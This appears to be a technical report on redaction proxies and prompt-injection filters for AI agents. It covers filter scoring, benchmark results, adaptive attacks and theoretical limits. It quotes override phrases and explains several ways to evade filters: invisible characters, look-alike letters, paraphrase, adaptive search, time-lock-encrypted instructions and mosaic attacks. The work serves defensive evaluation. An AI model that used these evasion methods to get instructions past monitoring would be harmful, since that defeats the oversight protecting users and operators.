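Deußer and colleagues tested models that are now old, and left out programming because they said it rarely involves personal data. The study is therefore a weak guide for coding agents, whose files often contain names, addresses and keys. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) did test prompts containing secrets. A small local model preferred the answer to the unredacted prompt in 80 per cent of 50 cases, though the same model had also written the answers.

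Realistic substitutes, such as "Maria" for "Alice", make the text read more naturally, but the model may treat them as facts. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) found that invented details often act as false premises in factual tasks. If a proxy changes a patient's home town, for example, the model may recommend a clinic in the wrong place. In *CIPHER* (2026), filling redacted records with plausible substitutes improved reasoning in 12 of 21 set-ups and made it worse in eight.

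Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, object to anonymisation because changing the input can change the output. Their alternative splits the model's work between an enclave and an ordinary graphics processor, which receives only scrambled numbers. The answer is identical to the original model's, but the provider has to rebuild its service around the method.

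### Placeholders in answers and tool calls

Restoring the original values in an answer works only if the model copies the placeholders correctly. Beskorovainyi had two local models write summaries and reply letters from masked documents. His tool restored at least 99 per cent of the placeholders in English, but only 94.6 per cent of those for names in Russian, where the ending of a surname changes with its role in the sentence. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), which uses substitutes instead of placeholders, restored every value that the model repeated exactly but could not restore values that it changed. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a system that leaves altered or invented placeholders unresolved, which is safer than guessing which values they stand for.

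For a coding agent, restoration can repair the broken edits described earlier. If the model quotes `<Password_1>`, the proxy puts the real password back before the edit runs. False alarms also do less harm, because the proxy restores the harmless string unchanged. But restoration can't help when the model needs the value itself, for example to work out why a program rejects a password that contains a quotation mark. Neither *Veil-Then-Reveal* nor Beskorovainyi tested tool calls, so there is little evidence of how often edits with restored values succeed.

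Restoring values in tool calls can also leak them. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to send `<Password_1>` to an attacker's address. The model has never seen the password, but if it follows the instruction, a proxy that restores every placeholder will insert the real password into the command. *BodhiPromptShield* restores values only at an authorised boundary. A proxy could apply the same rule by restoring a password in an edit to the file it came from, but leaving the placeholder in anything sent to the internet.

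## How prompt-injection filters score text and how often they err

An injection filter should catch an instruction like the one on that web page before the model reads it. The filter scores how closely the text resembles an attack and acts on high scores, because attackers can word such an instruction in too many ways to check against a list. Every filter of this kind misses some attacks and flags some harmless text.

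### From raw text to a decision

A typical filter cleans the text, scores it, compares the score with a threshold, and then blocks, edits or logs the request. Shroud first strips invisible characters, such as the zero-width space. If an attacker puts one in the middle of "ignore", the word looks unchanged to a reader and a language model may still process it as the same word, but a program searching for the exact string "ignore" will not find it.

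Normalisation deals with look-alike letters, such as the Cyrillic "о" and the Latin "o", which a computer treats as different characters. Unicode's standard normalisation converts variants such as full-width letters but does not convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, so a filter also needs its own table of look-alikes. Shroud has a separate setting for this.

Normalisation has to come before matching because the patterns are written for ordinary spelling. If matching came first, "ignоre all previous instructions" with one Cyrillic letter could score zero, and the proxy might then correct the spelling and forward a readable attack. 1claw's documentation is inconsistent about the order. In the text, normalisation comes early so that later filters check the true content, but in the diagram it comes after both redaction and injection scoring. A customer could find out which order is correct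 by sending a test sentence.

Cleaning can also damage legitimate text. Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters that Shroud strips, and replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would garble Russian. A proxy can avoid garbling Russian by scoring a normalised copy and forwarding the original letters.

Blocking is the safest response to a high score, but it can stop an agent from working. Because the agent resends its conversation with each request, one flagged tool result will block every later request until the agent drops that result. Editing out the suspicious words keeps the agent running but can create a new attack. If a filter deletes "ignore previous" once from "ignore ignore previous previous", the remaining words are "ignore previous", so the filter has to scan the edited text again. Logging doesn't interrupt the agent, but it doesn't stop attacks either. 1claw recommends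 starting with logging for coding assistants, because their normal traffic is full of shell commands and encoded text.

### Shroud's score, worked through

Shroud looks for patterns in six categories and adds up the weights of those it finds, up to a maximum of 1:

score = min(1, sum of the weights of the matched categories)

The weights are 0.6 for delimiter attacks, which imitate the end of the system prompt; 0.5 for instruction override ("Ignore previous instructions"); 0.4 for role manipulation ("You are now..."); 0.35 for requests to reveal the system prompt; and 0.3 each for encoded attacks and instructions hidden in data. Shroud blocks a request if its score is above the threshold (0.7 by default) and logs any other score above zero.

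| Categories matched | Score | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role manipulation | 0.4 | Logged | Logged | Logged |
| Instruction override | 0.5 | Logged | Logged | Logged |
| Delimiter attack | 0.6 | Blocked | Logged | Logged |
| Role manipulation and hidden instructions | 0.7 | Blocked | Logged | Logged |
| Role manipulation and instruction override | 0.9 | Blocked | Blocked | Logged |
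| Role manipulation and delimiter attack | 1.0 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

At the default threshold, no single category is enough to block a request, but 10 of the 15 possible pairs are. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 blocks all 15 pairs, and raising it to 0.9 blocks only three. Any three categories together score at least 0.95, so Shroud always blocks them.

The best-known attack phrase, "ignore all previous instructions", therefore scores only 0.5, too low to be blocked at the default threshold. Shroud's social-engineering detector also looks for the phrase, but in 1claw's default preset that detector only issues a warning. However, a developer who asks an agent to edit a chatbot's instructions could easily trigger a block. For example, a file that contains "You are now a support assistant" and "ignore previous instructions if the customer changes the subject" scores 0.9.

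The weights reflect how serious 1claw considers each category, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90 per cent chance of an attack. Only certain totals are possible, so small changes to the threshold often have no effect. For example, thresholds of 0.75 and 0.79 block exactly the same combinations.

### Patterns, classifiers and judges

Pattern matching is fast, and an auditor can see why a request was blocked. It works well on attacks that use the expected words, but an attacker can avoid "ignore" by writing that the earlier guidance has expired. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the patterns in his own open-source tool on 8,276 attacks from three collections. The patterns caught about 92 per cent of explicit overrides but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler instructions hidden in other text.

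A pattern filter can miss most attacks and still raise many false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) includes a simple pattern filter as a lower bound for its tests. The filter caught 3.5 per cent of attacks but flagged 22.9 per cent of harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts, because people who discuss attacks use the same words as attackers.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise a paraphrase that no hand-written pattern covers. It is usually a small language model that outputs a score from 0 to 1. Examples include PIGuard, an open detector from 2025, and Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Many classifiers process only 512 tokens at a time, so a proxy has to split a longer document into pieces for the classifier to process all of it.

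Changing a classifier's threshold often does little to reduce its errors. The best classifier that Shire and Kim trained scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, yet flagged 31 per cent of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. In one training run, about a third of all the harmless test prompts scored 0.9 or higher, while most of the rest scored below 0.1, so raising the threshold as far as 0.9 would have cleared few of the wrongly flagged prompts. The best threshold also varied between training runs, from 0.01 to 0.904. A customer therefore cannot assume that a threshold copied from another model, or kept after an update, will work well.

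The proxy can also use a general language model as a judge, sending it the text with a prompt to decide whether the text contains an attack. The judge can consider meaning and context, and the operator can change its task by rewriting the prompt. In *PromptArmor* (2025), using GPT-4.1 as a filter reduced successful attacks to zero on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks.

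A judge can fail by running out of tokens before it finishes its answer. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), this happened to one judge that reasons before answering on 63 of 300 prompts, 59 of which were attacks. The set-up treated unfinished answers as "harmless", so detection fell to 55 per cent. Treating them as attacks would have wrongly flagged only four of the 150 harmless prompts. A proxy's operator should therefore choose deliberately how to treat unfinished answers.

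A large judge model usually runs outside the enclave and would receive the original text, as would a large model used to find secrets. *Day 23｜Model Armor* (Fngi, 2026) makes this point about Google's Model Armor, a cloud service that screens prompts and responses. A small classifier can run inside the enclave, so the text doesn't have to leave it for screening.

### What fixed tests show

Most detectors score well on some public test, but those scores are weak evidence of how they will behave with an agent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on the text that agents receive. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, without running a language model. The results contained no attacks, so any alarm they triggered was false. He then planted attacks, repeated the calls, and labelled every result that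 had changed as injected. He also used BIPIA, an older test that hides attacks in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
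| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

The false-alarm columns use each detector's default threshold. For the detection columns, Liu set the threshold so that each detector flagged 1 per cent of the harmless text in each test. The difference is large for PIGuard, which at its default threshold caught nearly three quarters of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged a fifth of the harmless results in that test. When its threshold was set to flag only 1 per cent of them, it caught almost none of the attacks.

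PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a banking tool's message that read "Password updated." It did so well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks in the test. The training data also included most of the attacks Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When the attacks were inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52 per cent of those it had been trained on and 56 per cent of the others. Detection seems to depend on whether the training text had the same form as the text the detector will screen. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on documents and tool results with planted instructions, including five public datasets in which Liu found none of the test attacks.

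*AutoDojo* (2026) measured how false alarms affect a working agent. GPT-4o mini completed 65 per cent of harmless GitHub tasks without a filter, 55 per cent with PromptGuard, 30 per cent with PIGuard and 5 per cent with ProtectAI's detector. ProtectAI's detector stopped most of the attacks but left the agent hardly usable.

Prompt Guard 2 looks like a reasonable choice in Liu's results, but it does worse on text about security. Shire and Kim found that it flagged 15 per cent of their harmless prompts and caught 37 per cent of attacks. Other filters also make more mistakes on harmless prompts that contain suspicious words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite flagged 1.8 per cent of harmless prompts with one such word and 10.6 per cent of those with three. A company whose developers write security software will probably get more false alarms than one whose prompts rarely mention security.

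Liu tested only downloadable detectors, so there is less evidence about the large commercial services. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, found that Microsoft's Prompt Shields caught 36 to 48 per cent of attacks in three tests, with false-alarm rates of 0 to 7 per cent. They gathered the tools around August 2024, so the current version may be much better. Google's Model Armor reports one of four levels instead of a continuous score, according to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety filters in Southeast Asian languages. A customer can choose which level triggers an alarm but cannot set the threshold to allow, say, one false alarm in 1,000.

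*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current frontier models used as judges. Most of its attacks came from real websites, and each page had a copy that was identical except for the attack, so a detector could not succeed by recognising a page's subject or style. When given the pages' HTML code, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97 per cent of attacks but flagged 14 per cent of harmless pages. Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80 per cent of attacks and flagged 4 per cent of harmless pages. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for at least a quarter of the pages, and counting those refusals as alarms raised its false-alarm rate from 6.5 to 23.6 per cent.

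A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained did better than any of these models, catching about 98 per cent of attacks and flagging 1.4 per cent of harmless pages. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. However, its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, an advantage PIGuard also had on BIPIA. On a simplified text version of the same pages, its false-alarm rate rose to 7.4 per cent.

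Chen and colleagues also found that, across 15 models, in 74 per cent of cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model identified the page as an attack in a separate test. Models seem to miss attacks during a task that they can detect when asked to look for them, which is a good reason to run a separate check even when the agent's own model is capable.

All these results come from fixed attacks. Someone who can test wording against the filter will get more attacks through.

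### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent filter raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains an injection, and the filter catches 99 per cent of injections and flags 1 per cent of harmless requests. Out of a million requests:

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Injected requests | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless requests | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 |

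Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 per cent. In general, if π is the share of requests that contain an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Catching all 100 injections would add only one real alarm, so reducing false alarms matters far more. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag only about one in 10,000 harmless requests. Shire and Kim's harmless test set has 1,472 prompts, too few to confirm a rate that low even if the filter flagged none of them.

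Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million different pages that a browsing agent's classifier or a set of patterns had marked as suspicious. Three language models then voted on each page, and only 5.3 per cent got enough votes to count as real injections. This shows how much harmless text remains after a first selection, but it is not a clean measure of the classifier's precision because the patterns contributed many of the pages.

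A second filter can reduce false alarms. If the proxy sent the 10,098 flagged requests to a judge that caught 80 per cent of attacks and flagged 4 per cent of harmless text, about 79 attacks and 400 false alarms would remain. Roughly one alarm in six would then be real, but the filters together would miss 21 of the 100 attacks instead of one. This calculation assumes that the two filters' errors are unrelated, but in practice both will often misclassify the same text.

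False alarms add up over a session, just as missed secrets do. If each of 200 requests had an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, only about 13 per cent of sessions would finish without one. A company that blocks every flagged request would interrupt most long sessions, and its developers would soon ask for a higher threshold. Some false alarms are easy to avoid. When Liu ran PIGuard on tool results with the field names removed, the false-alarm rate fell from 20 to 6.7 per cent with almost no change in detection.

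### What scanning responses adds

A request filter has to predict whether the model will follow a piece of text, while a response filter can check what the model did. If the request filter misses the planted line in the poisoned help file and the model follows it, the reply will contain a command that sends a key file to an unfamiliar address. The agent has not run the command yet, so the proxy can still block it, provided the proxy holds back the streamed reply until the check is complete.

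Shroud scans replies for repeated attack phrases, suspicious addresses, embedded programs and image links that carry data. Many chat programs load images automatically, so if a model writes an image link to an attacker's server with a customer's card number in the address, the attacker receives the number without anyone clicking. By default, Shroud blocks a reply that scores 0.7 or higher, but 1claw's "balanced" preset changes the block to a warning, so the agent would still receive the reply.

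Response scanning can also correct an overcautious request filter. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) describes combined defences that wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of harmless retrieved texts. Most of these were technical documents containing instruction-like language. Scanning the response helped because it could show that the model had not acted on the flagged text.

A harmful reply can read like ordinary prose, as when a hidden instruction makes the model recommend a particular supplier or leave a warning out of a summary. A filter can also wrongly flag a harmless reply. A good summary of a report on prompt injection, for example, may quote the phrases that the filter looks for.

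### When an instruction in a document is legitimate

Some errors occur because the filter doesn't see what the user asked the agent to do. A project's help file might include the line "run the setup script before building". The agent should follow that line if the developer asked it to get the project working, but not if the developer asked only for a summary of the file. A filter that reads only the file must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

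A proxy can give a filter more context because it sees the whole conversation, including the developer's request and which text came from a tool. Liu gave two small language models the user's request along with each tool result. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, the models caught between 54 and 78 per cent of attacks in the agent tests, less than the best trained detector. Giving the request to a small classifier called Sheltron raised its false-alarm rate on τ-bench from 4.4 to 69.7 per cent, though its developers had not documented that use.

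More capable models will probably use context better, but the conversation may not contain enough information to tell whether a request is legitimate. *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do* (Stevens, 2026) gives the example of a support ticket containing the line "also send me last month's orders", which could be a customer's reasonable request or an attempt to get someone else's data. Suppose two companies tell their agents to "deal with the open tickets", and each has a ticket requesting that a report be sent to the same outside accountant. Only one company employs that accountant. If the traffic is identical, any filter that relies on it alone will treat both requests the same way and be wrong about one of them.

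Knowing where text came from helps only partly in setting a filter's threshold. 1claw suggests 0.8 for trusted internal documents and 0.5 or lower for web pages. Stevens argues that internal sources deserve no such trust, because any employee with editing rights can change a company document and a database query can return notes that customers typed in. He treats every tool result as untrusted and assumes that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions. In his design, an employee must approve the exact recipients and contents of an email before the agent can send it.

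## How filters fare against attackers who adapt to them

The detection rates given so far come from attacks that researchers chose before testing. A real attacker whose planted instruction fails can reword it and try again, so Liu treats the detection rates in his study as upper bounds.

Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is then

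1 − 0.99ᵏ

which reaches 95 per cent after 300 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one wording will usually block close copies of it. But an attacker who sees how each attempt fared can drop the approaches that fail and improve the ones that nearly work, which is much faster than guessing. This feedback is often easy to get. If the planted instruction tells an agent to send an email, the attacker knows it worked when the email arrives. The attacker can also open an account with the same proxy and practise there.

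### Four filters tested by programs and people

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of adaptive attacks. The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

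Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. The first calculates from a model's weights which changes to a text would help the attack. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for attacks that work. The third is a search program in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts. The fourth is a group of more than 500 people who entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

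The study tested its four injection filters against the search program and the human competitors. The search covered 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal from AgentDojo, with up to 800 tries at each. After every try, the program received the filter's verdict and confidence score. These results are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Filter | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | Median tries until first success |
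|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| ProtectAI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Google's Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |

The medians leave out the cases in which the search never succeeded. The fixed attack never succeeded against PIGuard, but the search succeeded in 71 per cent of cases. PIGuard still did better than the other filters, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it. Its resistance probably depends on the false alarms that blocked those tasks. In Liu's test, PIGuard caught almost no AgentDojo attacks when false alarms were rare, so it would lose most of this resistance at a practical setting. Nasr and colleagues raise the same doubt about all four filters.

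A more resistant model helped more than most of the filters did. GPT-5 Mini never followed the fixed attack, even without a filter. The adaptive search succeeded against it 75 per cent of the time both without a filter and with PromptGuard, but 56 per cent with Model Armor and 49 per cent with PIGuard.

The human competitors beat every challenge. People and the search program both attacked 29 combinations of model, defence and task. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the program succeeded on 69 per cent. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them took part and the program ran only once. Among the people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75 per cent.

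Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes and present the attacker's action as a routine step in the user's task. A filter that flagged them would also flag many real notes. Combining several filters did not stop the attacks either.

### How much an attacker needs to know

Nasr and colleagues let their search program see each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. Other studies gave the attacker more information or less.

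*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on 100 test cases, giving the attacker the weights of both the defence and the agent's model. An attacker with both can use a program to calculate changes that make the filter less likely to flag an attack and the agent more likely to follow it. These adapted attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence. ProtectAI's detector flagged 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 1 per cent of the adapted ones in one agent and 10 per cent in the other.

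Both agents used small models that few companies would now choose. The attack also requires the weights of the agent's model, which Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish for their leading models. Later research found this kind of calculation less effective on larger and newer models, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026).

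Access to source code alone also helps attackers. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of three defences, found the hidden prompts and assumptions in it, and then wrote attacks in ordinary language that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60 per cent. An attacker therefore no longer needs expertise to find weaknesses in published code.

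Attackers can also learn from a system's answers alone. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with only 4 billion parameters to write attacks this way. A strong defence blocks nearly all the early attempts and leaves few successes to learn from, so Yin and colleagues gave rare successes more weight. They trained the attacker on 100 examples from one set of questions, then tested it on 13 sets against eight defences. They concluded that current defences cannot both resist adaptive attacks and keep the system useful.

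The attacker in *AutoDojo* knew the least. It did not know which defence the agent used, saw only how often each text succeeded, and had six rounds to improve the text. Against an agent running GPT-4o mini with no filter, it succeeded 52 per cent of the time.

| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success after six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, which removes suspected instructions from the text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
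| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

Against this weaker attacker, the filters stopped a good share of the attacks. PIGuard did even better on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the attack success rate rose only from 0 to 4.6 per cent. ProtectAI did best on GPT-4o mini. But on every model tested, ProtectAI and PIGuard each reduced the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks by a quarter to a half.

The adaptive attack's success also depended heavily on the user's request. The attack got past PIGuard 17 per cent of the time when the request named the action and all its details, and 54 per cent of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as every task on an online to-do list. An attacker can add a task to such a list in the same style as the others. Developers often give coding agents similarly open-ended requests, such as "fix the open issues".

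### Results that look better

*CodeSentinel* (2026), which looks for instructions hidden in program code, lost relatively little in its developers' adaptive test. Its F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.74 when an attacker who knew its design used decoys to mislead it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked good in their developers' tests.

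There is stronger evidence of progress in the models themselves. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a swarm of 16 AI agents that shared notes while attacking a model on 100 simulated tasks, with up to 320 tries at each. The agents always tried to make the model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. This makes the test demanding, because a model cannot pass just by recognising dangerous actions.

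| Model under attack | Tasks on which it resisted 150 tries | Tasks on which it resisted the full number |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 1 |

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters around the Gemini models, so Argon's result shows what the model can resist alone. In one smaller experiment, they kept Google's external defences on for the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the attack succeeded on 6 of 80 AgentDojo tasks within 25 tries. They did not report the same experiment without those defences, so this result does not show how much the filters contributed.

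A filter that passed a demanding adaptive test last year may fail against attackers using this year's models. Argon resisted 150 tries on all 100 tasks when the swarm ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the swarm succeeded on 13 of them when it ran on Argon itself.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Two theoretical papers show that perfect filtering is impossible under certain assumptions, but readers can infer much less about ordinary attackers from the theorems than the papers' titles suggest.

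Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider a filter that runs much faster than the model it guards, as a small classifier in a proxy does. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which someone can create quickly but which takes everyone else a fixed number of steps to solve. The classic version asks for

r^(2^t) mod n, where n = p × q

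Solving the puzzle means starting with r, squaring t times, and taking the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows n's prime factors, p and q, can take a shortcut. Suppose n is 77, or 7 × 11, r is 2, and t is 10. A solver who doesn't know the factors has to square ten times. The puzzle's creator can first reduce the exponent, 2¹⁰ or 1,024, to its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a t large enough that the filter would run out of time.

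The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the puzzle's answer as the key. Encrypted text looks random, so the attacker can use it in place of the random word choices made by a program that writes harmless prompts. The resulting prompt reads like any other. The model has time to recover the encrypted instruction, solve the puzzle and obey the instruction. A much faster filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

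The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe, and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide something in. Under those conditions, it proves that there is some model that such a filter cannot protect, but it does not prove this for every model. Ball and colleagues designed their model to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and they acknowledge that this behaviour is contrived. An ordinary commercial model has no such behaviour for an attacker to exploit. The theorem also does not establish what share of ordinary injections a filter can catch. Its practical lesson is that an attacker can hide instructions in anything that a model can decode and its filter cannot.

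Ball and colleagues also prove that even a filter slower than the model fails if the model cooperates with the attacker and the two share a secret. They show that filters that rewrite prompts fail too if the hidden message survives the rewriting. For filters that check a model's answers, their theorem applies only when it is hard to tell whether an answer is harmful. A proxy often has an easier task, such as detecting that a command would send a file to an unapproved address.

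In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a filter can block text based on its meaning. They start with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so, as they acknowledge, it does not strictly apply to real machines. The theorem also allows for a filter that recognises many harmful programs but misses others.

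Their own theorem covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the filter does not know which codes the reader can undo. Any innocent-looking answer could then be a harmful one in code, so a filter that must block everything with a possible harmful meaning has to block every answer or none. Exact matching has the same problem with encoded passwords.

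That conclusion holds only if the filter must be certain. If some risk is acceptable, the filter can let an ordinary English sentence through, because it is very unlikely to be a coded password. The theorem also assumes that the reader is part of the scheme, but in an injection attack the reader is usually a developer who knows nothing about it. The attacker has to get the coding instructions past the request filter, get the model to follow them, and then have the coded text delivered somewhere. Defenders have a chance to stop the attack at each step, and restricting where the text can be sent works even if nobody can decode it.

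Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic" attacks, which divide a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. Their example is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Programs that encrypt or delete files are ordinary, so a proxy that scores each request separately could approve every part.

### Rules that both clients and attackers can read

An ordinary cloud service can keep its filter private. If a proxy in an enclave does the same, clients may be unable to rebuild its image to check the measurement, because they need everything in the image, which may include the filter's patterns, classifier weights and thresholds.

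An attacker can build the same image and privately test thousands of wordings, getting an exact score for each. Nobody limits the number of tries or receives an alert. The attacker can also use the classifier's weights to calculate useful changes to the wording, as Zhan and Fang's team did. The attacker would still lack the weights of the agent's model but could test the best wordings on that model through an ordinary account. The victim's proxy might then receive only the attempt that works.

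A common reply is that secrecy is a weak defence anyway, and Nasr and colleagues' results partly support this. Google keeps Model Armor's design private, while anyone can download PromptGuard, yet the search needed a median of 22 tries against Model Armor and 21 against PromptGuard. Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a system works, a principle they credit to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Encryption can meet this standard because its security depends on a key that users can keep secret and replace, but most filters have no equivalent of a key.

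The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden task and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. In a test on Llama 3.3 70B, an adaptive search for attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know about MELON and 95 per cent of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Secrecy therefore stopped some attacks, but MELON was a poor defence even when its design was secret.

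Secrecy also makes independent checks harder. Liu could examine the training data of only two of the 15 detectors he tested. He found that one of them, PIGuard, had been trained on the benchmark where it scored so well.

### Committing to private weights

A vendor could publish the program but keep the classifier's weights private. The measured program would contain a hash of the weights and refuse to load any others. If w is the weights file, r is a long random number and H is a hash function, the published value would be

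h = H(r, w)

The random number r matters most for settings with few possible values. If the vendor published a plain hash of a threshold between 0 and 1 with two decimal places, an attacker could hash all 101 possible values and find the match. The vendor would keep r and the weights private and send both to the enclave encrypted.

The hash lets clients confirm that everyone gets the same classifier and that the operator has not quietly replaced it, but it does not show that the classifier works. For example, the classifier could be deliberately built to never flag text containing a particular phrase. An outside auditor could test the private weights and sign a report that includes h, but clients would have to trust the auditor, and the tests would need to include adaptive attacks.

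Keeping a filter's weights private is less risky for clients than keeping its code private. Weights are numbers that a public program uses to calculate a score, so they cannot open a connection and send a prompt elsewhere. The program must load them in a format that cannot contain executable code, and should use the score only to decide what to do with the text. Maliciously chosen weights could then still let attacks through, block harmless requests, or leak a little information to the host through the pattern of blocked requests. But clients could verify from the public code that the proxy does not copy their prompts to the operator.

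This seems a reasonable compromise for a vendor that wants to protect its classifier. Attackers can no longer practise on a private copy, but they can still buy an account and practise on the real service.

### Slowing down the practice

Rate limits can slow that practice. Suppose a proxy suspends an account for the rest of the day after ten flagged requests, and every failed try is flagged. An attacker who needs 46 tries, the median against PIGuard, would take about five days with one account or one day with five accounts. A limit on total requests would help less, because a busy coding agent can send 46 requests in an hour.

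Limiting an attacker's tries is more useful when the model itself is hard to attack. Against Gemini 4 Argon, Kurakin and colleagues' swarm succeeded on 13 tasks within 150 tries and on 34 with its full allowance, so a limit of 150 would have prevented more than half of its successes.

However, attackers can take what they learn from one target to the next. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted the swarm on 35 of 100 tasks when the swarm started with no record of earlier successes, but on only 5 when the swarm could record what worked and reuse it on later tasks. Per-account limits do not prevent this learning, and no limit applies to an attacker who has a complete copy of the filter.

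The proxy can also reveal less after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues found that a plain yes or no is of little use to a search program, although counts of its successes were enough for *AutoDojo*'s attacker. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, hiding the target model's reasoning from the attacker raised the number of tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted attack from 61 to 73 out of 100. A proxy could return only "blocked" and put the score and the matching rule in a log that the customer can read. False alarms would then be slightly more annoying for developers, who would have to look up the reason.

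### Why a filter can still be worth running

Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, but still call detectors "useful—but limited". Kurakin and colleagues write that defences should include several layers rather than depend only on making models more resistant. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that companies building agents now say openly that better models are unlikely to solve injection fully. It argues that the question for an agent with tools is what the agent is allowed to do.

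One argument for a filter is that many attackers will copy an old attack instead of developing a new one. This argument only supports filters that stop old attacks, and some do not. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 30 per cent to zero, while PromptGuard reduced it only to 26 per cent and Model Armor to 28. A buyer should therefore check that a filter stops well-known attacks before paying for it.

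Filters also increase the number of tries an attack needs. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median rose from 13 without a filter to between 21 and 46 with one. The extra tries are little trouble for an automated attacker, but they matter more to someone who has to plant text on a real website and wait for an agent to read it, because each failed try may take days.

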